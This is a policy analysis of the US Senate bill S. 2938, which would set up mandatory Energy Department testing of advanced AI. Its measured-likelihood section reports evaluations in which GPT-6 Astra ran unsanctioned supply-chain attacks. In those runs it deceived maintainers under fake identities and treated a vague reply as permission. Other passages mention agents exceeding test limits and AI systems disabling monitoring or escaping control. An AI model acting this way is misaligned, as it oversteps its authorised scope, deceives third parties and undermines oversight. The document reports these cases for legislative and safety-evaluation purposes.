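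A narrower definition of scheming would exclude many ordinary false statements, but testers would have to show that the model had a hidden goal, which developers could dispute in almost every case. The bill's focus on deception is easier to apply because testers can compare a model's report with a record of what it did. They would still have to judge whether a false report was a lie or a mistake.

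A better solution might be to keep the broad definitions and grade incidents by severity. OpenAI did this in the simulation that Socket described, where the published count included only flags of severity three or higher. The bill does not require such a scale, but the Secretary could adopt one.

The definition's breadth matters less because S. 2938 does not penalize developers for incidents. But if Congress later used the same definition in a law requiring reports of every incident, companies might have to report every time an AI system ignored a word limit.

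### Weapons, infrastructure and attempts

The bill's item on weaponization covers foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organizations and any "other" adversary of the US government. It defines foreign adversaries by a list in Commerce Department regulations. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, the list contained China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan government of Nicolás Maduro. The State Department designates the terrorist organizations.

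The broadest part of this item is the phrase "another adversary of the United States Government", which the bill does not define. It could include an American militia planning to attack a federal building. It probably doesn't include somebody who wants to bomb a former employer, since that person is an enemy of the company, not the government. FedScoop left this part out when it summarized the item as weaponization "by foreign adversaries".

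The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported three 2025 cases of criminals misusing Claude that are hard to classify. North Koreans used the model to get remote jobs at American technology companies by fraud. North Korea is on the list, but it is a stretch to call a fraudulent job application a weapon. Another criminal used Claude to steal data and extort money, and a third used it to build ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The last two uses look more like weapons, but the users were not obviously adversaries of the government.

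Tests of what a model can do cover only part of the risk of weaponization. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which the Department would need to know to estimate the risk of weaponization.

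The law that the bill cites defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. The bill's item covers threats to reliability as well as safety, and it doesn't require hostile intent. If a power company's AI system badly underestimated demand on a hot day and part of the national grid failed, this would be an adverse AI incident. The item also covers some threats that the word "adversary" leaves out. For example, a ransomware gang that shut down a major pipeline would threaten critical infrastructure even if it was not hostile to the government.

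Including attempts is useful for testing because an agent that tries to disable its monitoring and fails has still shown something about how it behaves, and it may have failed only because the monitoring was good. However, the bill does not specify who must make the attempt. If a terrorist asks a model how to destroy an electrical substation and the model refuses, the request is arguably an attempt that relates to an AI system. Counting such requests would provide more information about the model's users than about the model.

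### Liberties, competition and jobs

The item on civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets is hard to test and loosely worded. Read literally, the "and" requires all three to erode, so a model that put half the country's bookkeepers out of work without affecting anyone's civil liberties would not count. Courts sometimes read "and" as covering each part of a list separately, and the senators surely meant it that way.

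A bigger difficulty is that the bill calls for the likelihood of incidents "for a given advanced AI system", while a labor market responds to all such systems together. Suppose companies use five similar models, and a fifth of bookkeeping jobs disappear within three years. If any one of those models had never existed, most companies would have used the other four, and the jobs would probably have disappeared anyway. The effect of each model alone would be close to zero even though the five together had caused the loss, and no test of a single model can resolve this problem.

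The bill also leaves "significant" and "healthy" undefined. A technology that replaces 50,000 bookkeepers and creates 60,000 better-paid jobs elsewhere might be healthy for the labor market as a whole but disastrous for many of the bookkeepers. The Secretary would have to decide whose losses count and over how many years, a judgment more political than technical.

### Artificial superintelligence

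Superintelligence is not itself an adverse AI incident. The bill defines it separately, for use in the Secretary's work for Congress. To qualify, an AI must meet three conditions, or someone must be able to modify it easily so that it does:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
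- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A system can meet the condition on human performance by matching people, which is a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, reserved it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Many researchers would call a system that only matched people "artificial general intelligence".

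The condition on self-modification makes danger part of the definition. An AI that ran a factory alone for years and outperformed people at most jobs would not qualify if it could not change its own functions, though one might still want Congress to hear about it. But the words "potentially" and "could plausibly" set a very low standard of proof, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree about the same model.

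The phrase "can easily be modified" prevents a developer from avoiding the definition by switching off a feature that anyone could switch back on. The bill does not specify how much work counts as easy, though presumably an afternoon of programming does and another year of training does not.

### A measured likelihood

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, is perhaps the best example of a measured "likelihood". In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

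To get these figures, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a hacking challenge with a list of networks it could attack and a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with another AI model writing the response to each command. The researchers had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate programs that OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity.

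In a typical attack, Astra picked an open-source project that the target seemed to use and wrote malicious code for it. It then created a fake identity and asked the project's maintainer to accept the code. The reported rates are the share of runs in which the model at least tried to deliver the malicious code.

The researchers ran 100 scenarios five times each, for about 500 runs. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on 29.2% would be about 4 percentage points. But runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. If they always had the same result, there would effectively be only 100 observations, and the margin would be about 9 points. Even with that margin, the gap between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance. Järviniemi and colleagues later reported 32% for Astra, 7% for Sol and 60% for Mythos 5 on the same kind of test.

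This behavior most clearly fits the bill's item on operating beyond the scope people intended. It probably also breaks the operators' rules, although the standard instructions listed the permitted networks without expressly forbidding all others. The headline in Help Net Security better fits a smaller experiment, in which the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to ten scenarios that had produced many attacks. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, and those four clearly violated the instructions.

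The other items fit less well. Astra was pursuing the goal it had been given, by means it should not have used. It deceived maintainers, who were neither its designers nor its operators, so its deception did not meet the bill's definition of scheming. It was also not acting very secretively, since it asked the operator's permission for a specific action in 82% of runs in the same ten scenarios. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. No foreign adversary was involved, and a threat to critical infrastructure would depend on who used the software. Runs that ended before the malicious code was delivered might still count as attempts.

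The 29.2% comes from scenarios the researchers wrote to bring out this behavior, so it doesn't measure how often Astra would attack somebody in ordinary use. Few customers give a model a hacking challenge that it has already failed to solve for hours. To estimate a real-world rate, one would multiply the 29.2% by the share of tasks that resemble the test and by the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. If, to use invented numbers, one task in 100,000 were similar enough and the safeguards stopped nine attacks in ten, the result would be about 0.3 attacks per million tasks. The simulation doesn't supply real values for either number.

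Astra may also have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might attack less often when it believed the targets were real. Souly and colleagues still considered the behavior concerning, partly because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong, as when it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63 characters. The 29.2% could be too low even for the test itself, since some runs ended while Astra was still trying to create an account.

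Not all the evidence comes from simulations. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had gone beyond the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs, and some of their actions targeted real people and organizations. But these runs were hacking exercises too, so we can infer little from the 8% rate about a model answering emails or preparing accounts.

OpenAI's own results rank the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. Socket reports 34 flags for Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol. Both results can hold because a model can behave better than its predecessor in routine work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem. Neither model therefore has a single likelihood of an adverse incident, and the Secretary would have to report a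 separate figure for each kind of work, along with which safeguards were on during the test.

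## What the program must report, and to whom

Under S. 2938, developers would give the Secretary of Energy code, training data, weights and other materials on request. The program would give participating developers a formal report on its tests. The Secretary would send Congress a plan for federal oversight of AI within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and update it at least once a year.

The bill does not require anyone to publish any of this. A hospital choosing between two models could see the Department's findings only if the developers or the Department shared them. Developers could presumably quote the unclassified parts of good reports in their advertising and keep bad reports private. Congress could publish the plan, but much of it might draw on classified tests, and the bill does not call for an unclassified version, although many national security laws require one for similar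 reports.

### Incidents after release

Developers would also have no duty to report incidents on their own initiative. If a company's coding agent broke into another firm's server, the company could stay silent unless the Secretary had requested information that covered the break-in. The Secretary would be unlikely to request it without already knowing about the incident.

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. It requires developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). But three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, and the state decided that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 did not qualify (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law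 didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026)).

Biometric Update quoted Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, as cautioning that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough". Ho wanted lawmakers to add reporting of adverse events, so that the government and the public could learn about the technology as it evolved. The article suggested that the yearly updates to Congress would partly fill this gap, which seems a little optimistic because the updates would draw mainly on the program's tests.

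The Secretary might be able to make a standing request for every developer's incident records. The program has to collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents, so the records are arguably "necessary to carry out the program". A developer could object that the program is supposed to get this data by testing systems, and the bill does not settle the point.

### The plan for permanent oversight

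Section 5(c) lists six things the plan must contain, including a summary and analysis of the test results, covering behavior such as weaponization, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and automated AI development.

Self-replication means a model copies itself to another computer and runs there. Testers could give a model a funded, simulated cloud account and see whether it could rent a server, move its weights there and start a second copy. Automated AI development means AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) warns that full automation of this research could cause an "intelligence explosion". Neither ability is in itself an adverse AI incident as the bill defines it, so if the Department tested only for those incidents, it could have little to put in this part of the plan.

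The Secretary must also recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. A standard describes what an acceptable system is like, and certification confirms that a particular system meets it. A license is permission that a developer needs before taking an action such as releasing a model. The bill uses the word "shall" for these measures, although MIRI's analyst wrote that the plan "can include" them. On a literal reading, the Secretary would have to recommend some licensing requirements even if she concluded from the tests that licensing would do no good.

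This fits badly with the bill's stated purpose of basing regulatory decisions on empirical testing. Hawley and Blumenthal had called for licensing in 2023, and they seem to have decided part of the regulatory response before any testing. The Secretary could probably get around this by recommending very light requirements, since the bill also requires the regulatory response to match the risks.

The plan must outline proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services. Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second. Together they pass 10^26 operations in about 96 days. A cloud provider could automatically notify the government when a customer used that many chips for that long, without inspecting the model. The government would then learn of large training runs, which the bill does not expressly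 require developers to announce. But a company that used its chips to answer customers' questions would trigger the same notice, and the rule would impose duties on cloud providers, which have none under S. 2938 unless they are also developers. Biometric Update connected this item to interest in "circuit breakers" for dangerous jumps in capability, though the bill mentions only monitoring.

These proposals must be based on observed relationships between computing resources and what AI systems can do. The program's data might not show these relationships clearly, because only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have to take part. If every model tested used between 10^26 and 5×10^26 operations, differences in design could easily hide the effect of compute.

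Another required part deals with algorithmic efficiency. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. If the number needed halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2027 would take about 8×10^23 in 2034, less than a hundredth of the bill's threshold. The Secretary must therefore propose "adaptive governance strategies" that stay effective as this happens. These could include a threshold that falls on a fixed schedule or one based on test results, but Congress would have to approve either.

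The Secretary must also suggest any organizational changes or funding that permanent oversight may need, such as a new office or agency. S. 2938 provides no money, so the Secretary could use these recommendations to ask for some. However, the Secretary would be judging whether the Department should keep the job, and department heads do not often recommend giving up their own programs. The bill does not require a second opinion from outside the Department.

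The remaining item is an evaluation of whether the tested systems could exceed human oversight, approach superintelligence or pose existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It must also cover competition, labor markets and civil liberties, and give Congress options for responding to any "scenarios of imminent concern" that the tests identify. But the bill requires the plan to be updated only once a year. If testers found in January that a model could copy itself out of a company's network, the Secretary could warn Congress the same day but would not have to report it until the next update, perhaps eleven months later.

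### From test results to advice

Paragraphs (6) to (8) of section 5(b) describe the work that supports these recommendations. Paragraph (6) requires the program to "inform the creation of" standards, regulatory options, guidelines and governance mechanisms. The program would supply evidence to whoever writes them, such as NIST or Congress, but could not issue binding rules itself. For example, if testers found that agents broke rules mainly when they were stuck, NIST could advise companies to include unsolvable tasks in their own tests.

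Paragraph (7) requires the program to help Congress determine whether "controlled AI systems" could reach superintelligence, exceed human control or threaten humanity's existence. The program would provide "comprehensive empirical evaluations and risk assessments", and Congress would make the judgment. Reason reported instead that the program itself would determine the potential for superintelligence. The bill does not define "controlled", which probably refers to systems that people can still control.

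Testers can't run an experiment on human extinction, so their evidence would have to be indirect. They could measure abilities that a dangerous system would need, such as disabling its monitoring, and how fast these improve from one model to the next. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from these measurements would take a lot of judgment.

### Nationalization

Paragraph (8) requires the program to develop "proposed options" for the government to prevent or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". These include "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Nationalization usually means that a government takes ownership of private companies or their property.

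The paragraph requires written proposals but does not let the Secretary or the president take over a company, and the bill's only penalty is the fine. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize most of the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. S. 2938 would not provide that authority for AI companies. Congress would have to pass another law to allow a takeover, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners just compensation.

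The bill doesn't make clear when the program would have to start this work. Biometric Update read the paragraph to mean that the program would develop options only if testing suggested that superintelligence was likely. The paragraph could also mean that the program should prepare options in advance, for use if that happened. The second reading makes more sense, because an emergency plan isn't much use if officials start writing it during the emergency.

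The bill does not define nationalization, a word people use for quite different arrangements. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that in mid-2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% stakes in the big AI companies, and that President Trump was open to government stakes of some kind. Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) also counts subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes as nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun, although seizure is unlikely in most democracies.

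Many of these arrangements would do little about superintelligence. If the government owned 10% of a company without voting rights, it might collect dividends while the engineers carried on as before. A power to stop particular training runs would be far more relevant, even if the government owned no part of the company.

The best argument for naming nationalization is that Congress should consider the idea before it has to decide. If a system seemed about to escape human control, members would have little time to work out who would run a seized laboratory or whether its engineers would stay. Those preparing an earlier study could answer these questions, and could conclude that nationalization was a bad idea. Congress set a precedent in 1946, when it made the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department, the owner of the country's fissionable material. It did not allow private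 ownership until 1964.

MIRI's analyst welcomed the clause as a sign that the sponsors were taking superintelligence seriously. Some writers want nationalization itself. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

Reason called the clause ominous, and Biometric Update called it possibly the most controversial in the bill. Thierer argued that under government ownership, officials would decide which firms and technologies deserved support, and competition and innovation would suffer. He preferred broad taxes or generally applicable regulations. Dolan said state ownership could also deter private capital, politicize AI governance and leave taxpayers with losses.

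These are mostly objections to nationalizing companies, and the Secretary could include all of them in her proposals. A more direct objection to the clause is that it could make the testing less effective. Developers would be giving their weights to a department that was also drafting options for nationalizing their companies, so they would have a reason to share as little as possible. It is also doubtful that public ownership would solve the underlying problem, since a government laboratory could lose control of a superintelligent system too.

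Deleting "potential nationalization" would have little legal effect, because "other strategic measures" is broad enough to include it. But while the bill names nationalization explicitly, the Secretary can hardly leave it out. Some people who would otherwise accept compulsory testing may also withhold support for the bill because of the phrase.

### AI development abroad

The Department could not test a model that a Chinese company trained and used only in China. MIRI's analyst asked Congress to require that the plan also cover how the US government could be sure that the development of superintelligence was "being appropriately prevented or managed beyond its borders". The analyst argued that monitoring and restraining American developers would not be enough, because superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever a company built it. The solution would most likely be international agreements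 and ways to verify that countries were keeping them. The analyst also thought passing the bill would make the United States more credible in negotiations.

The addition would partly answer a common complaint that American AI rules hold back American companies while foreign ones race ahead. The Secretary could probably cover the subject anyway, since nothing in section 5(c) excludes it. But the plan must draw directly on the program's results, and few of those would be about development abroad. The program's work on monitoring hardware might be the most useful part, because a method for detecting large training runs in American data centers could help verify an agreement with another country, if that country allowed the monitoring. Negotiating the agreement would mainly be the State Department's job, and the bill does not require the Secretary to consult that department.

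### A timetable from 1 January 2027

If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Date | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 (90 days) | The Secretary has set up the program |
| 27 December 2027 (360 days) | Congress has the first plan |
| At least once a year after that | Congress gets an updated plan |
| 1 January 2034 (seven years) | The program ends unless Congress renews it |

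The first two deadlines are 270 days apart, and only part of that time could go to testing. If the staff spent two months obtaining model weights and preparing secure computers, and the last ten weeks writing the plan and consulting other agencies, they would have about 20 weeks for tests.

Automated tests would fit easily. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack on AISI's network cost $168 a run. At that price, ten runs for each of 30 models would cost about $50,000, and testers could do many of them at once. Red-teaming would be a tighter fit. At 200 hours of skilled work per model, 30 models would take 6,000 hours, or just over 17 weeks for ten people working 35 hours a week. With enough staff, the Department could have reasonable evidence on hacking, jailbreaks and some kinds of scheming by the end of 2027. It could also draw on its earlier nuclear tests.

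The rest of the plan would have much less evidence to support it. A trial with volunteers, like the one in biology, would probably finish too late, and there would be little employment data on models released that year. The Secretary must also identify "key trends", but one round of tests mostly shows how models compare at one point in time. The Secretary could add earlier results from CAISI if it shared them.

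Congress might be stuck with a bad licensing law if it passed one on this evidence, but people could come to harm while it waited for better evidence. Ziosi calls this an "evidence dilemma". The yearly updates are a sensible response, because the Secretary could start with provisional recommendations and correct them as results came in. Still, little in the bill would make her keep to the schedule. It sets no penalty for a late plan, whereas a developer that handed over its weights a week late would owe at least $7 million.

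If each update came a year after the last, Congress would receive six of them. The final one would be due on 27 December 2033, five days before the program ended. That would be too late to help members decide whether to renew it. The seven-year limit probably makes the bill more acceptable to members who dislike permanent programs, and it gives Congress a date by which to judge whether the testing was worthwhile. But the country would hold two presidential elections in that time, and a new Secretary could use an update to reverse a predecessor's recommendations without giving reasons. Congress would not have to vote on any version of the plan or hold a hearing on it.

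## October 2025 to June 2026: responses and the first months in committee

S. 2938 drew few public responses in its first nine months, most of them from advocacy groups and commentators. The companies that the bill would cover, the industry's trade associations and the White House all appear to have taken no public position on it.

### Supporters and critics

Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the bill at once. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "a welcome show of bipartisan support" after a year in which, he said, Congress had debated whether to abolish AI regulation. MacKenzie also quoted his main argument, that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to "get serious about federal oversight". The companies should find this awkward to dispute because it relies on their own claims. It is less persuasive to people who think the companies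 exaggerate to attract investors, although those skeptics might still worry about AI systems that can already break into computer networks.

The analyst at MIRI, giving a personal view in November 2025, was even more positive ("overall, it looks great to me"). The analyst did not think the bill would prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early, but saw it as a valuable first step because the Department would learn to assess AI systems and its regular reports would help the government act. The analyst's main reservations were that the bill does not address development abroad and has no disclosure rules for training and internal use.

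These two supporters probably want different things in the long run. Carson spoke of transparency, accountability and guardrails, while MIRI's analyst hopes for worldwide restraints on superintelligence. The bill can suit both because it mostly provides for collecting information and leaves the harder decisions to a later Congress.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposed both this bill and Hawley's liability bill. It considered his fears about jobs overblown and thought neither bill was likely to pass as written. It was more worried that Republican support for such measures might mean Congress was ready to regulate the industry more tightly, which it thought would set the country back in its competition with foreign AI developers. Reason did not estimate how much time or money developers would spend on the testing. An estimate would be hard to make because so much depends on what the Secretary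 asks for, but without one it is difficult to tell whether the setback would be serious or trivial.

The closest thing to a developer's view of the bill came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. He had criticized a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as "too blunt" and urged Congress to require developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and risk management plans before release. Biometric Update saw an emerging consensus in this but noted that his remarks did not endorse the bill. That caution is warranted because a company can publish a description of its tests without revealing anything valuable, whereas S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy demand its model weights and training data.

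The companies may have had objections despite their silence. A bill without a hearing gives them little reason to oppose it publicly, and they may have told senators their views in private. When the senators introduced the bill, Axios reported that the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. This was the administration's general position on AI rules, not a response to this bill.

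### The bill in the Commerce Committee

There is no sign that the Commerce Committee held a hearing on the bill or a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. In June 2026, the *S. 2938* page on LegisLetter, a bill-tracking site, still listed the bill's referral to the committee as the latest action and recorded no floor debate.

The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, is probably much of the reason, because he wanted a different kind of AI law. He had supported the ten-year ban on state regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. In September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. According to Biometric Update, he was also pushing for federal AI rules to prevent what he called a chaotic patchwork of state laws. S. 2938 would make testing compulsory under federal law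 and leave state requirements in place, so it offered Cruz nothing he wanted.

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican on the committee, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, its senior Democrat, had their own bill, which would give CAISI a basis in law. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST and therefore CAISI, so its members may well have preferred to build up a body they already knew rather than create a new program at the Energy Department.

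Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined Blumenthal as the bill's second cosponsor in March 2026, on the 19th according to PRIA, another bill tracker. She was more useful to Hawley than most senators would have been because she sat on the Commerce Committee and chaired one of its subcommittees. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on Coyle's blog Chemical Facility Security News, pointed this out and suggested that the bill's sponsors might now have enough influence to get it considered. It added, without naming any company, that the AI industry's opposition could still stop the bill.

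By June, the committee had not voted on the bill, despite Blackburn's support. LegisLetter listed her as the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members and named 14 Republicans who had not signed on, which implies 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats. If only Blackburn and the Democrats had voted for the bill, it would have failed in a 14–14 tie. The sponsors therefore needed at least one more Republican, and they needed Cruz to schedule the vote. Blackburn could press him to do so, but as a subcommittee chair she could not put the bill on the full committee's agenda.

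No House member appears to have introduced a companion bill to S. 2938. The closest House proposal in this period was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in early June. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Obernolte's office describes a different design, with central roles for CAISI and "independent verification organizations." Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the draft would also override some state laws. S. 2938 would not expressly do so. Axios added that the White House was skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, so Hawley and Blumenthal had little reason to expect its help.

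### Senator Blackburn's draft

Blackburn had adopted the idea of an Energy Department testing program before she cosponsored S. 2938. On 19 December 2025 she released a summary of a proposed national AI law, which her office announced in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 9 of the summary included an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" at the Department. She published the full text on 18 March 2026, the day before she became a cosponsor.

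The draft has 291 pages and 17 titles. Blackburn called it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, an acronym for a much longer name. Its subjects include children's safety online, copyright, product liability, political bias in AI systems and the electricity costs of data centers. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reported that the draft combined proposals from Blackburn and colleagues in both parties.

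Title VI of the draft contains almost all of S. 2938. Blackburn kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the duty to take part, the bar on deployment and the minimum fine of $1 million a day. She also kept the plan for Congress, the seven-year limit and all eight of the program's activities, including the options for nationalization. She made three substantive changes.

First, she left out section 2, which states the sense of Congress and the program's purposes. Neither part would impose a duty, but a judge deciding whether the Secretary needed a developer's weights might have consulted the purposes.

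She also replaced the bill's definition of artificial intelligence with one that Congress adopted in 2020. The two definitions are so similar that it is hard to think of a system that only one would cover.

The change in the start date matters more. Blackburn's act would take effect 180 days after the president signed it, except where it provides otherwise. S. 2938 has no such delay, so it could accidentally ban covered models until the program existed. If the president signed Blackburn's version on 1 January 2027, the Department would have to set up the program by 1 April, but developers' duties would not begin until 30 June. Companies would have three months to prepare, and there would be no accidental ban.

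The delay has a cost, however. The Secretary's first plan would still be due on 27 December 2027, so she would have only 180 days in which she could compel developers to hand over their models, and she would have to test the models and write the plan in that time. (It is also slightly odd to make the Secretary meet a 90-day deadline under a law that mostly takes effect after 180 days. Presumably the 90-day deadline counts as an exception.)

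Some of the surrounding titles would also affect the program. Title II would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and the Labor Department would publish the results. These figures could help the Energy Department with labor markets, the subject it is least equipped to study, but the companies would not have to report which AI model replaced their workers.

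Title IX would give CAISI the legal basis it lacks. The government would then have two testing bodies under different secretaries, and only the Energy Department's could demand materials under Title VI. Title VI does not mention CAISI or require the two bodies to share results.

The draft is less clear about state law than Blackburn's promise of "one federal rulebook" suggests. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the draft would preempt, or override, state law. But section 1701 preserves generally applicable laws, even when they address AI, and Title VI does not expressly override any state law. A developer covered by California's Senate Bill 53 would therefore probably have to comply with both that law and the Energy Department's program.

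### Reactions to the draft

Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee and trying to lead the Senate's work on AI. She had also been working with the White House on the draft, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026), who expected the negotiations to continue. This does not establish that the White House supported the testing program. On 20 March, two days after she published her draft, the administration released its own nonbinding framework for AI legislation, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

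The most detailed criticism of the program in these months was a response to Blackburn's copy of it. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation agreed that the government needed to be able to evaluate advanced AI but saw no reason to duplicate CAISI at the Energy Department, especially without new money. CAISI already had relationships with the leading developers and the national laboratories, and the think tank wanted Congress to fund CAISI to test models with the companies' cooperation.

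The complaint about duplication is fair for many kinds of test, since the Commerce and Energy departments had agreed in 2024 that Commerce would lead on most risks other than nuclear and radiological ones. It is less convincing for nuclear weapons risks, because the Energy Department has the experts and the classified information.

The think tank also argued that the creation of CAISI had settled the debate over compulsory testing in favor of voluntary standards, and called the result "a healthy equilibrium". This claim is weaker because a Commerce Secretary created CAISI by renaming an existing institute, and Congress never voted on whether testing should be voluntary. Blackburn's draft and S. 2938 were attempts to have Congress decide.

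Its evidence on security is harder to dismiss. The think tank cited 159 successful cyber intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into business networks at the Department and the NNSA in the SolarWinds breach of 2020. In July 2025, foreign hackers broke into the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes roughly 80% of the non-nuclear components in American nuclear weapons. The intrusion figures are old, and a breach of business networks does not show that thieves could reach model weights on a classified computer. But neither S. 2938 nor Title VI requires the Department to keep the weights on a classified computer.

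The think tank stretched its source in one place. It quoted the White House framework's advice that Congress should stop the government from coercing AI companies to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan reasons, and told Blackburn's supporters to heed it. That advice is about political interference with what AI systems tell people and has little bearing on whether a developer should give the Department its weights for a safety test.

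### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a different kind of testing. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending computer networks against attack. Section 3, which covers advanced AI models before their release, gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

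The agencies had to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyberattacks and cyber defense, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision in consultation with other officials. They also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

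The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. This period is counted back from the partners' access, not from the public launch. For example, a company that plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone else in October could give the government access on 2 August, on 25 August, or not at all. If officials found something alarming, the order would not give them the power to delay either release.

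Trump also stated that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limit ruled out using the order to make testing compulsory, and it was close to the opposite of what Hawley and Blumenthal had asked for in 2023.

| | S. 2938 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Developers must take part and hand over materials on request | Developers may give the government access |
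| Timing | Developers must be in compliance whenever they deploy; no fixed period for testing | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Agency | Department of Energy | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the framework; the NSA decides which models are covered |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | None |

In the example above, S. 2938 would apply from 1 September at the latest, because giving the banks and power companies access already counts as deployment. By then the company would have to be taking part in the program and have answered the Secretary's requests. Otherwise it would owe at least $1 million for each day it let the banks and power companies use the model.

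The two measures could also cover different models. A model trained with 3×10^25 operations would be exempt from the bill, but the NSA could designate it under the order if it were very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The bill would cover a chemistry model trained with 2×10^26 operations, but the order would not, since its tests measure only cyber abilities. For cyberattacks, a standard based on what a model can do seems better than one based on compute. But the order leaves out other dangers that the bill's program would study, such as help with biological weapons and deception by AI systems.

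The order also protects confidentiality better than the bill does. It sets requirements for the government's access on security, insider threats, intellectual property and disclosure, and S. 2938 has no such requirements. Developers who volunteer their models would have an express promise of protection, while developers compelled by the bill would have to rely on other laws.

The order's obvious weakness is that developers can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned of gaps if major developers declined, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It suggested that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. The briefing cited the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act,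 a House bill, as an example of a bill that would require testing, but did not mention S. 2938. The omission may reflect how little attention S. 2938 was getting by then.

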